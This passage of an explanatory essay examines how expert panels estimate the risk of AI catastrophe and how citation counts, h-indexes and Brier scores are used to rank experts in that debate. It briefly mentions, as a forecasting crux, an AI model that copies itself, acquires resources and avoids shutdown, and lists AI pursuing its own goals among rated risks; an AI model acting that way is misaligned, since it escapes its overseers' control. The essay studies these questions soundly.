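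Alexander offered a simpler explanation: many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and even a smart person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. If so, more time on AI alone should have brought the sides together.

### Twenty-two people and one question

The institute tried this in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned participants. The organisers picked people for their strong disagreement, so the relevant result is whether the gap between the two groups shrank. The size of the gap is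 not evidence about opinion in general.

The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. They spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing online and meeting on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
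|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the drop from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Yet each side could summarise the other's arguments well. As Rosenberg and colleagues say, this is moderate evidence against Alexander's explanation, but with 11 people on each side it can't be stronger. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he saw no sign that the two sides would have agreed after 1,000 hours either.

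The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind, mostly ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both sides agreed that such a finding would be bad news, but learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

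Some arithmetic shows why a crux can matter so much in principle and so little in expectation. The sceptics gave the METR finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 1%. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

0.1% = (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × *x*)

This makes *x* about 0.09%. The sceptics' estimate of the risk would rise tenfold if METR found these abilities, but they were 99% sure that it would barely change.

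The two sides agreed on more than is apparent from their headline numbers. Both saw a roughly 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being, the median probability was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. Much of the dispute was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

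The two groups' dates reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species have often been killed off when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals were when humans reached new continents. Neither starting point is foolish, and it is hard to see what an opponent could say in eight weeks to change either one.

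Scholars who work together to settle a dispute often fail to change each other's minds, even when they can run experiments. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and about 41% said it was complicated. The tournament's result looks less surprising given that forecasters can't run experiments on human extinction.

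### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which is due to question the same people regularly until 2028. At launch it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. Most questions have precise rules for deciding who was right. Members also explain their forecasts, and wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves of questions.

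Those waves covered general progress in AI, its use in science and its spread through society. The experts' forecasts differed little by profession. When the institute compared each pair of expert groups on each suitable question, 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This counts against the idea that economists, as a profession, expect much less of AI than computer scientists do. It does not overturn Müller and Bostrom's finding that the choice of group matters, because comparisons between groups of about 70 people can miss moderate differences and the questions were about progress rather than extinction.

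The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates of the probability that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Members had to assume either that AI in 2030 would be only a capable assistant ("slow progress") or that it would match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks ("rapid progress").

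| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The size of disaster is the same as in the 2022 tournament, so the figures for 2100 can be compared with caution. In 2022 the AI specialists gave 12% without assuming anything about the speed of progress. In 2026 the median LEAP expert gave less than that even for a world with AI as good as the best humans. The estimate was lower despite four years of fast progress, most likely because the tournament's experts came disproportionately from circles already worried about existential risk, while most LEAP experts are economists, policy specialists and people from industry.

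The estimated risk for 2050 and 2100 is about five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Faster AI may not account for all of the difference, because a world in which AI advances that quickly might also have fiercer rivalry between states, which would be dangerous in itself. Members also said that faster progress would directly add to the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

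Superforecasters thought smaller disasters were more likely than experts did. Their median probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Some forecasters wrote that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. Disagreement about this may explain much of the gap between forecasters who gave such a catastrophe a 1% chance and those who gave it 10%.

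The wave also shows that a question's rules can determine whether an event counts. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

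### What the panel's 23% meant

LEAP's first report misdescribed the panel's forecasts for the three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute wrote in 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In November of that year, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the institute had announced the results, pointed out that it had asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality.

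One objection was that the closest of the three descriptions may still be a poor match, so someone could pick "rapid" in 2030 without thinking that everything in that description had come true. The institute soon agreed to correct this.

The other objection was more serious, because a share of votes is not a probability. Two members could both answer 23% for rapid progress but hold different beliefs. One is certain that 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, which gives "rapid" no chance of winning the vote. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of AI so advanced that everybody on the panel picks "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will, which gives "rapid" a 23% chance of winning. Readers can't tell from the answers alone which belief a member holds.

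The institute accepted this as well and changed both the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The critics praised the institute for correcting the error.

The 2026 forecasts don't depend on the disputed figures, because members had to suppose that a scenario had come about. But anyone who wants a single overall estimate of the risk has to weight the slow, moderate and rapid cases by how likely they are. The 2025 answers don't provide those weights, so using 23% and 28% would be a mistake.

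### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A Delphi study surveys experts in rounds and lets them revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran one between September and November 2025 to find out which of 24 AI risks deserve the most attention. The risks included discrimination, fraud, job losses, environmental harm, AI-assisted weapons and systems that pursue goals of their own.

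The team recruited from a database of conference attendees, published authors and people recommended by colleagues. It also recruited through participants' nominations, professional networks and a public form where people could volunteer. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team invited 826 people from its database or after a nomination, and 163 of them (20%) took part to the end. There is no comparable rate for the other routes. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, but only nine said they worked for a company building frontier AI.

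Members rated the severity only of risks on which they considered themselves expert. The number who did so ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the opacity of AI systems. This rule keeps out ill-informed guesses, but people tend to specialise in risks that worry them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and that people who volunteer for such a study are probably more concerned than other experts.

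For each risk, members divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this once for "business as usual", without any new measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their answers. The table gives the average probability of the catastrophic level for some of the highest-scoring risks.

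| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With precautions, five still exceeded 10% and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

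The order of the top few means little because their margins of error overlap. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes every other figure in that column. The experts also disagreed most about these worst outcomes.

### A million deaths is not extinction

Someone who reads that experts give 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance of "catastrophe" by 2030 may conclude that P(doom) has soared. But the Delphi study set its bar far lower than the other panels did:

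| Panel | What counts | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | More than 1 million deaths, or a loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable harm to rights, democracy or society | 2030 |
| LEAP, ninth wave | Death of more than 10% of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years | 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| 2022 tournament, extinction question | Human extinction | 2100 |

A disaster that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive, and an outcome can reach the top level through financial losses alone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people and businesses reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five such years in the United States alone would exceed $100 billion. AI causes only part of those losses, but an expert could easily give fraud a substantial chance of reaching the top level without expecting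 any deaths. The average for false information was 12.8%, and hardly anyone can have meant that as the chance of human extinction.

Readers also can't add up the 24 figures to get an overall probability. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. It would be only 10% if every disaster that counted under one heading counted under all 18. Some disasters do fit more than one heading. A pathogen designed with AI's help, for example, belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn against inferring a high one.

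They also explain that their results look so much higher than those of earlier tournaments, whose estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, because those tournaments counted only disasters with at least 800 million deaths. One figure can't be converted into the other, because nobody asked the Delphi experts how to divide their 21.5% between a costly accident and the end of humanity.

The study is more useful for its original purpose of comparing risks on a single scale, although the ranking still depends on the method. Members also picked the three risks that concerned them most, this time from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. As in the surveys of AI researchers, the risks that worry people most are not necessarily the ones they consider most destructive.

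### Pressure to agree, and people who leave

Discussion lets people correct their misreadings of questions and learn facts they lacked. In the study of risks to New Zealand's coastal ecosystems, experts who gave their estimates in groups became more consistent and more uncertain, and greater uncertainty is a reasonable response to hearing good arguments on the other side. But discussion can also make people agree for bad reasons, such as deference to a famous colleague.

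Too much agreement makes a panel less informative than its size suggests. Suppose that *n* members make errors of similar size, and that the correlation between any two members' errors is *ρ*. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With 100 members and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to about five. If discussion makes each estimate better but also raises the correlation, the group's average can end up worse.

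The Delphi method guards against deference by hiding who said what, but members can still drift towards the middle when a chart shows them everyone else's answers. To save time, Saeri's team also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which makes it easy to leave them unchanged. An answer that stays the same for three rounds may therefore reflect either conviction or a wish to finish quickly.

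In the 2022 tournament, there was evidently little pressure to conform between the two camps, so the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% remained largely separate judgements. Pressure within each camp may have been stronger. In the follow-up study, one of the most informative cruxes for either group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would be more likely to treat such a shift as a sign of new evidence than to simply follow their friends. In either case, members of a group would be influenced by one another's views, so 11 people provide fewer than 11 independent judgements.

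Dropouts can make a panel appear to agree more even if no one has changed their mind. If eight members of a ten-person panel put a risk at 5% and two put it at 40%, the average is 12%. If the two tire of being outnumbered and leave, the next round's average is 5%. In the Delphi study, 58 of the 272 experts (21%) did not complete all three rounds. That is a modest loss for a survey this long, and people also leave for ordinary reasons such as being busy. Organisers can check whether dropouts affected the result by recalculating the first round's averages for only those who finished. If these match the whole panel's first-round averages, the departures did little to shift the result.

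## How rankings by publications and citations are built

A citation ranking uses only existing records of who cited whom, so question wording can't distort it and nobody can refuse to take part. But whoever compiles it has to choose the people, database, field, date and measure, and changing any of these choices can change the order.

### People, database, field, date and measure

Research.com, a website that publishes yearly lists of leading scientists, examined 279,971 profiles for its 2026 edition, according to University of Pittsburgh's *Multiple SCI and ISP Faculty Members Rank Among Top U.S. and World* (2026). To appear on the computer science list, a person needs a score of at least 30 on the site's "D-index", an h-index for work within a single discipline, according to BIFOLD's *Klaus-Robert Müller Among Top 20 Computer Scientists Worldwide*. By contrast, people who want to settle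 an argument about AI risk have usually ranked a dozen or fewer hand-picked names.

A researcher's citation count depends on the database, because each one covers different publications. Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record* reported that in late 2025 Yoshua Bengio became the first person with more than a million citations on Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic work. In mid-2026 AnswerThis' *Yoshua Bengio*, a profile on a literature-search site, gave him 479,505. Google Scholar typically reports 1.5 to 3 times as many citations as the open database OpenAlex, according to Profalytics' *Geoffrey E. Hinton*, because it includes theses, books and other material that OpenAlex leaves out. Databases also contain errors. The AnswerThis profile lists Bengio's employer as a university centre in Mila, Algeria, apparently because the city shares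 its name with Mila, the AI institute he founded in Montreal.

Fields differ in how many people publish and how many references they put in each paper, so citation counts are a poor guide to the relative importance of papers from different fields. A 2014 paper that Bengio co-wrote on generative adversarial nets, a method for producing realistic images, has about 105,000 citations. Semafor's *AI ‘Godfather’ hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar* (2025) compares this with 11,000 for Einstein's 1915 paper on general relativity. Machine learning is an enormous and fast-growing field, and eight of the ten most cited papers of this century belong to it.

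Citation counts grow daily, so the date of a count matters too. "Deep learning", a 2015 review article by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, has 75,636 citations on Bengio's AnswerThis page, 77,667 on Hinton's and 81,179 on LeCun's. The counts probably differ because the site updated the three pages at different times.

Ranking people by number of papers rewards those who publish a lot, even if few others use their results. Ranking them by citations can put someone near the top for a small part in one famous paper. In 2005, the physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed the h-index, a single number meant to avoid both problems, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*.

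### Calculating an h-index

The h-index is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Take an invented researcher with seven papers, and put their citation counts in descending order:

50, 18, 9, 6, 5, 3, 1

The h-index is 5. The fifth paper has 5 citations, so five papers have at least 5 each, but the sixth has only 3, so there are not six papers with at least 6.

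If the top paper had 5,000 citations instead of 50, the h-index would still be 5. This keeps one lucky hit from dominating the score, but it also undervalues researchers known for a few papers that changed their field. Hirsch acknowledges this, writing that a high h-index reliably indicates high accomplishment but a low one does not reliably indicate its absence. He also warns that people who work outside the mainstream of their subject will not reach the highest scores. For most of its history, the study of extinction from AI was well outside the mainstream of computer science.

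### Correcting for career length

An h-index can't fall, and it grows even if a researcher's work gets no better. Suppose someone publishes four papers a year and each paper is cited four times a year. After 20 years, the 40 papers from the first decade have each been out for at least ten years, so each has at least 40 citations and the researcher's h-index is 40. After 40 years at the same rate, it is 80.

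In general, with *p* papers a year and *c* citations a year for each paper, the h-index after *n* years is

*h* = *n* × *cp* / (*c* + *p*)

The score, *h*, rises in a straight line. Hirsch proposed comparing people of different ages by the slope, *m* = *h*/*n*, where *n* is the number of years since a person's first paper. From the records of physicists, he concluded that a slope of about 1 indicates a successful scientist, 2 an outstanding one and 3 "truly unique individuals". In the example, the slope is 2 throughout.

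The correction works only while a researcher keeps publishing at the same pace. About 49% of the physics Nobel laureates Hirsch examined had a slope below 1, mainly because the prize often comes long after a laureate's most productive years. The benchmarks come from physics, and scores in other fields can be much higher. The top physicist in Hirsch's data had an h-index of 110, while the top life scientist had 191.

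### Correcting for co-authors and field

The ordinary h-index gives every author of a paper full credit, however many there are. One remedy is to divide each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the h-index. Another, by the physicist Michael Schreiber, keeps the full citation counts but counts a paper with three authors as a third of a paper in the ranking. The table applies both methods to the same seven papers.

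| Citations | Authors | Citations per author | Papers so far, after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 3 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.37 |

From highest to lowest, the citations per author are 25, 6, 6, 3, 3, 1 and 1. Three papers have at least 3 each, but there are not four with at least 4, so this version of the index is 3. Schreiber's version is the largest value in the last column that does not exceed the number of citations in the same row. This is 2.37, for the fifth paper, because the sixth has a value of 3.37 but only 3 citations.

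Schreiber's index is one of six ingredients in a composite score that Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack (2016), in *Multiple Citation Indicators and Their Composite across Scientific Disciplines*, built to correct for co-authorship. The others are total citations, the h-index, and the citations to papers on which the person is the sole author, the sole or first author, or the sole, first or last author. In most fields the first and last names on a paper belong to the people who contributed most. For each ingredient *x*, the score includes

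ln(*x* + 1) / ln(*x*max + 1)

where *x*max is the highest value that any scientist in the database has. Each ingredient therefore contributes between 0 and 1, and the maximum total is 6. The logarithm makes very large counts matter less. With the published maximum of 259,310 citations, someone who goes from 10,000 citations to 100,000 gains only about 0.18 points from the first ingredient.

Only 322 of the 1,000 scientists with the highest scores on the new composite measure were also among the 1,000 with the most citations in 2013. Of the 1,000 most cited, 122 had no citations for any paper on which they were sole, first or last author. Ioannidis and colleagues looked up 20 such people and found mostly physics professors in large collaborations, but also two postdoctoral researchers and a web application developer. The composite also ranked more Nobel laureates highly, placing 31 of the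 47 laureates of 2011 to 2015 among the top 14,150 scientists, compared with 18 for the h-index and 15 for total citations.

The formula does not adjust for field, but *A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field* (Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues, 2019) sorts nearly seven million authors into 22 fields and 176 subfields, so that each can be compared with others in the same area. To be in the top tenth of their field, authors needed 1,741 citations in physics and astronomy, 574 in information and communication technologies, and 217 in philosophy and theology. With 250 citations, a philosopher would therefore be in the top tenth but a computer scientist would not. Ioannidis and colleagues discourage raw comparisons across very different fields, but most popular rankings of people in the AI risk debate make them.

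The database also shows each score without self-citations. Among the 100,000 top scientists, self-citations typically made up 12.7% of a scientist's citations, but for one person the figure was 93.8%. The compilers update the database every year, and it now ranks more than 200,000 people. *Mapping local cluster separation, global community structure, and leadership concentration*, a study of top-ranked dermatologists, notes that lists based on whole careers still favour senior scholars.

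### The weakening link with awards

If an h-index measures standing in a field, people with high scores should also tend to win the field's prizes. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, tested this with the 1,000 most cited researchers they could identify in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics). They collected the researchers' publications from Google Scholar and Scopus, a commercial database, and identified 1,848 awards the researchers had received, including Nobel Prizes, Turing Awards and memberships of national academies. About three-quarters of the researchers had no award.

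For each year, they ranked the researchers once by h-index and once by number of awards, then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's τ. This is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for reversed rankings. In the Scopus data for physics, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. Averaged over all four fields and both databases, it fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The h-index also became worse at predicting who would have awards five years later.

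Koltun and Hafner link the decline to changes in authorship. The highly cited physicists averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, because huge collaborations list every member on every paper. The decline remained after the researchers removed everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper, so these collaborations don't fully explain it. When they divided each paper's citations among its authors, as in the example above, the agreement with awards did not decline; it was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019.

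Everyone in the study was already among the most cited people in their field. The results are good evidence that small differences in h-index between eminent scientists mean little, but they do not show that the h-index fails to distinguish an eminent scientist from a beginner. Awards are also just another sign of reputation, so even perfect agreement between prizes and citations would not show whether either predicts who is right.

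### Alfred MacDonald's ranking

The writer Alfred MacDonald used citations to argue that the most expert people are not worried about extinction from AI. Metafact, a fact-checking platform, had asked experts, "Is AI an existential threat to humanity?" Eleven people answered, and ScienceAlert's *Here's why AI is not an existential threat to humanity*, an article based on their replies, concluded that such a threat currently seems unlikely. In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, MacDonald left out one person whose expertise was only adjacent to AI. Of the other ten, six had chosen "unlikely", two "extremely unlikely", one "likely" and one "near certain".

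MacDonald then looked up each person's citations and h-index, and added two people who had not taken part, LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky. MacDonald considered LeCun's record so large that "he could be this article alone", and was sure Yudkowsky would have chosen "near certain".

| Person | Side | Answered the poll | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y. LeCun | Unworried | No | 293,633 | 140 |
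| Y. Wang | Unworried | Yes | 15,361 | 67 |
| A. Bundy | Unworried | Yes | 10,049 | 45 |
| R. Yampolskiy | Worried | Yes | 6,279 | 44 |
| A. Chella | Unworried | Yes | 3,840 | 32 |
| S. Fahlman | Unworried | Yes | 12,341 | 29 |
| M. O'Brien | Unworried | Yes | 2,598 | 23 |
| B. Nye | Worried | Yes | 1,336 | 17 |
| E. Yudkowsky | Worried | No | 1,021 | 13 |
| G. Montañez | Unworried | Yes | 402 | 11 |
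| D. Pal | Unworried | Yes | 755 | 10 |
| E. Hadoux | Unworried | Yes | 246 | 9 |

MacDonald concluded from this that "experts considerably more versed in this research" disagree with Yudkowsky, and that warnings of doom contradict the expert consensus.

The ten people who answered the poll do not show the pattern that MacDonald describes. The median h-index is 26 for the eight unworried experts and 30.5 for the two worried ones. The worried two rank third and seventh of the ten by h-index, which is about what you would expect if two of the ten were picked at random. Citations do not show a clear pattern either, because the worried experts have the higher median (about 3,800 against 3,200) but the unworried experts have the higher mean (about 5,700 against 3,800).

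The additions reverse the order of the medians, mostly because of Yudkowsky. LeCun's very large record raises the median of the unworried only from 26 to 29. Yudkowsky's figure of 13 lowers the median of the worried from 30.5 to 17, because that group had only two members before he was added.

If the table can include famous people who did not answer but whose views are known, Hinton and Bengio belong in it as much as LeCun does. MacDonald concedes that LeCun's position is "not directly stated" in the post the article relies on, while Hinton and Bengio both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. AnswerThis gives Hinton an h-index of 137 and Bengio one of 187.

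| People counted | Median h-index, unworried | Median h-index, worried |
|---|---|---|
| The ten who answered | 26 (8 people) | 30.5 (2 people) |
| With LeCun and Yudkowsky | 29 (9 people) | 17 (3 people) |
| With Hinton and Bengio as well | 29 (9 people) | 44 (5 people) |

The worried group is now ahead again, with a median h-index of 44 against 29. The figures come from different sources and years, which would normally be a serious flaw. LeCun's h-index, for example, is 140 in MacDonald's table but 118 on AnswerThis, although an h-index can't go down. These differences don't change the result here, because the worried group's median is 44 as long as two of its scores are above 44, and the other group's median is 29 with either figure for LeCun.

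It is unclear which side Hinton belongs on, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10–20% could reasonably answer "unlikely" in a poll like Metafact's. If he is counted among the unworried and Bengio among the worried, both medians are 30.5.

Groups of two, three or five people are too small to support a conclusion in either direction, and so is the group of ten that split 8:2. Even if the ten had been a random sample of AI experts, which they were not, the true share on the "unlikely" side could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports a similar poll of five experts. Three said AI poses no existential risk, so one change of mind would have reversed the headline result.

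The table also lacks most of the corrections needed for a fair comparison. MacDonald quotes Hirsch's three levels of achievement, which depend on years of activity, but does not give the length of anyone's career. The table also does not adjust for co-authors or subfield. The ranking of individuals also depends on the measure used, since Scott Fahlman has more citations than Alan Bundy but a much lower h-index. By MacDonald's account, the opinions were already five years old, which is a long time in AI.

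MacDonald's claim holds up much better if it is narrowed to say that Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster is rare among AI researchers. Only about one respondent in twenty in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a probability above 70%, and that finding does not depend on h-indexes.

The experts' reasons are also more useful than their scores. Fahlman argued that humans evolved a drive for self-preservation and sometimes for dominance, while AI systems will not inherently have such instincts and their makers will try to keep them from emerging. Bundy argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine can be brilliant at one thing and hopeless at everything else, and that the danger comes from people trusting machines that are too stupid. Roman Yampolskiy, on the other side, argued that nobody has shown that controlling a highly capable AI is even possible. A reader can test these arguments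 against what AI systems have since become able to do, whatever the experts' h-indexes are.

### The appeal to the most-cited scientists

People who think AI risk is serious also rank scientists. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) addresses whether to worry by citing a survey of "the world's top-cited living AI scientists", then reports what "AI scientists" expect. The survey was evidently Müller and Bostrom's, judging by its definition of advanced AI.

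Today the argument is usually about Bengio and Hinton. Mila's *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* (2025) calls Bengio the most-cited living scientist in any field, and his own website describes him as the "most-cited AI researcher". The argument's main strength is that it is hard to accuse either of them of misunderstanding the technology.

Bengio and Hinton are eminent whichever database is used. Bengio is first on Google Scholar and first in Research.com's ranking for 2025, with an h-index of 223, according to *World online ranking of best computer scientists 2025 report* (2025). He was third among scientists of all kinds on the list that Ioannidis's team compiles from Scopus, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio is now the third most influential scientist in the world*. In this respect the argument is stronger than MacDonald's, because no reasonable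 change of method would make Bengio or Hinton obscure.

An argument that cites only the top two computer scientists is weaker in its choice of people. It leaves out LeCun, who has about 250,000 citations on AnswerThis and thinks the danger is slight, and there is no statistical reason to stop at two. Including him makes the split 2:1, which is no more informative than MacDonald's 8:2.

The same paper can raise the rank of co-authors who disagree about AI risk. LeCun's two most cited papers on AnswerThis, the "Deep learning" review and a 1998 paper on recognising handwritten documents, account for 56% of his citations on the site. Bengio, who fears extinction from AI, co-wrote both. LeCun dismisses that risk, so citations to these papers can't be evidence for either view.

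Those citations are also for work on subjects other than AI risk. The most cited papers by all three men are about how to make machines learn. Hinton is a co-author of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*. Profalytics counts 256 citations for it, less than 0.1 percent of his total of about 448,000.

To test fairly whether the most-cited scientists are more worried, researchers would have to choose the list before anyone knew the answers, then ask everyone on it. Müller and Bostrom did this with their 100 most-cited authors, but only 29 replied. AI Impacts' much larger survey found a small effect of seniority, which is better evidence than any list of famous names. It doesn't support the claim that leading scientists are either more or less worried than their colleagues.

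In a Scientific American article, Bengio said he pays "as little as possible" attention to his own citation count. An information scientist quoted in the article called his record "clearly outstanding" but called raw counts "crude metrics" that less scrupulous researchers have learned to manipulate.

### Counting papers on existential risk itself

Some rankings avoid the mismatch of subjects by counting only work on the question at hand. One example lists the 25 researchers with the most academic articles on existential risk. It uses a database run by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, for which software searches Scopus for papers that may be relevant and people then judge whether they are. The compiler wrote a short program to count each author's approved papers, without considering citations.

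This count is clearly better on relevance, because researchers can't get onto the list for improving image recognition. But the list covers every kind of existential risk, so a specialist in feeding people after a nuclear war can rank above someone who works only on AI. The compiler guessed that about half of the relevant papers from 2022 concerned AI.

The list also leaves out work that its database doesn't cover. Scopus does not index preprint sites such as arXiv, where machine-learning researchers post much of their work, and it includes books only occasionally. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did more to spread concern about AI than most journal articles have, but it would count as only one publication even if the database included it. Essays and forum posts don't count, although much of the debate about AI risk has taken place in them. Readers of the list pointed out that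 it omitted Ajeya Cotra, whose influential work on forecasting advanced AI mostly appeared outside journals. The database had only one paper by Jess Whittlestone, a well-known researcher on AI policy, because its search terms had missed the rest.

Research inside AI companies is even harder to count. Staff who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities may know more about near-term risk than any professor, but their employers decide what they can publish, so they could study that risk for years without publishing an article.

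Counting articles also gives a careless paper the same weight as an excellent one. One reader complained that several people on the list churned out mediocre papers, and another noted that a few pieces of research on existential risk have far more impact than the rest. Weighting by citations would help a little, but it would bring back the problems of field, date and co-authorship. The compiler never presented the list as a measure of merit, and changed its title after readers objected that "top 25 existential risk researchers" implied it was one.

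Adding up the counts by institution made the University of Louisville the fifth most productive organisation in the field. One reader objected that nobody should infer this from the data. Yampolskiy works there, and a single prolific author can raise a whole university's rank. A paper by several colleagues also counts once for each of them, so an organisation whose staff write together looks more productive than one whose staff write the same number of papers alone.

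Self-selection affects this list too, since people who dismiss the idea of extinction from AI rarely write many papers about it. A ranking by all citations instead favours people who built the technology, whatever they think of its dangers. A compiler who wanted both kinds of expert could count only citations to each author's work on AI risk, including preprints, books and essays, but would first have to decide which essays count as research.

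## Ranking experts by the accuracy of their forecasts

The accuracy of experts' past forecasts is more relevant than their citation counts to deciding whose warnings to believe, because a researcher can collect thousands of citations without predicting anything. But a ranking by forecast accuracy can only use questions that already have answers, and for AI these have mostly concerned test scores, revenue and mathematics.

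### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

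The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Here are two invented forecasters on the same three questions:

| Question | Outcome | Nora | Her squared error | Felix | His squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
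| Will an AI win a certain coding contest? | Yes (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Will a certain AI company go bankrupt? | No (0) | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Will parliament pass a certain AI law? | No (0) | 70% | 0.49 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Brier score | | | 0.18 | | 0.16 |

Felix wins even though Nora was closer on two of the three questions, because squaring the errors penalizes a large miss heavily. Without the third question, Nora would win easily, with a score of 0.025 against Felix's 0.16. Both did better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything, but three questions are far too few to show who is the better forecaster.

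The score also encourages honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, the expected score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. This holds for people who want a good score. People who only care about coming first among hundreds of competitors can gain by exaggerating, since a cautious forecast rarely wins.

### Cooke's method

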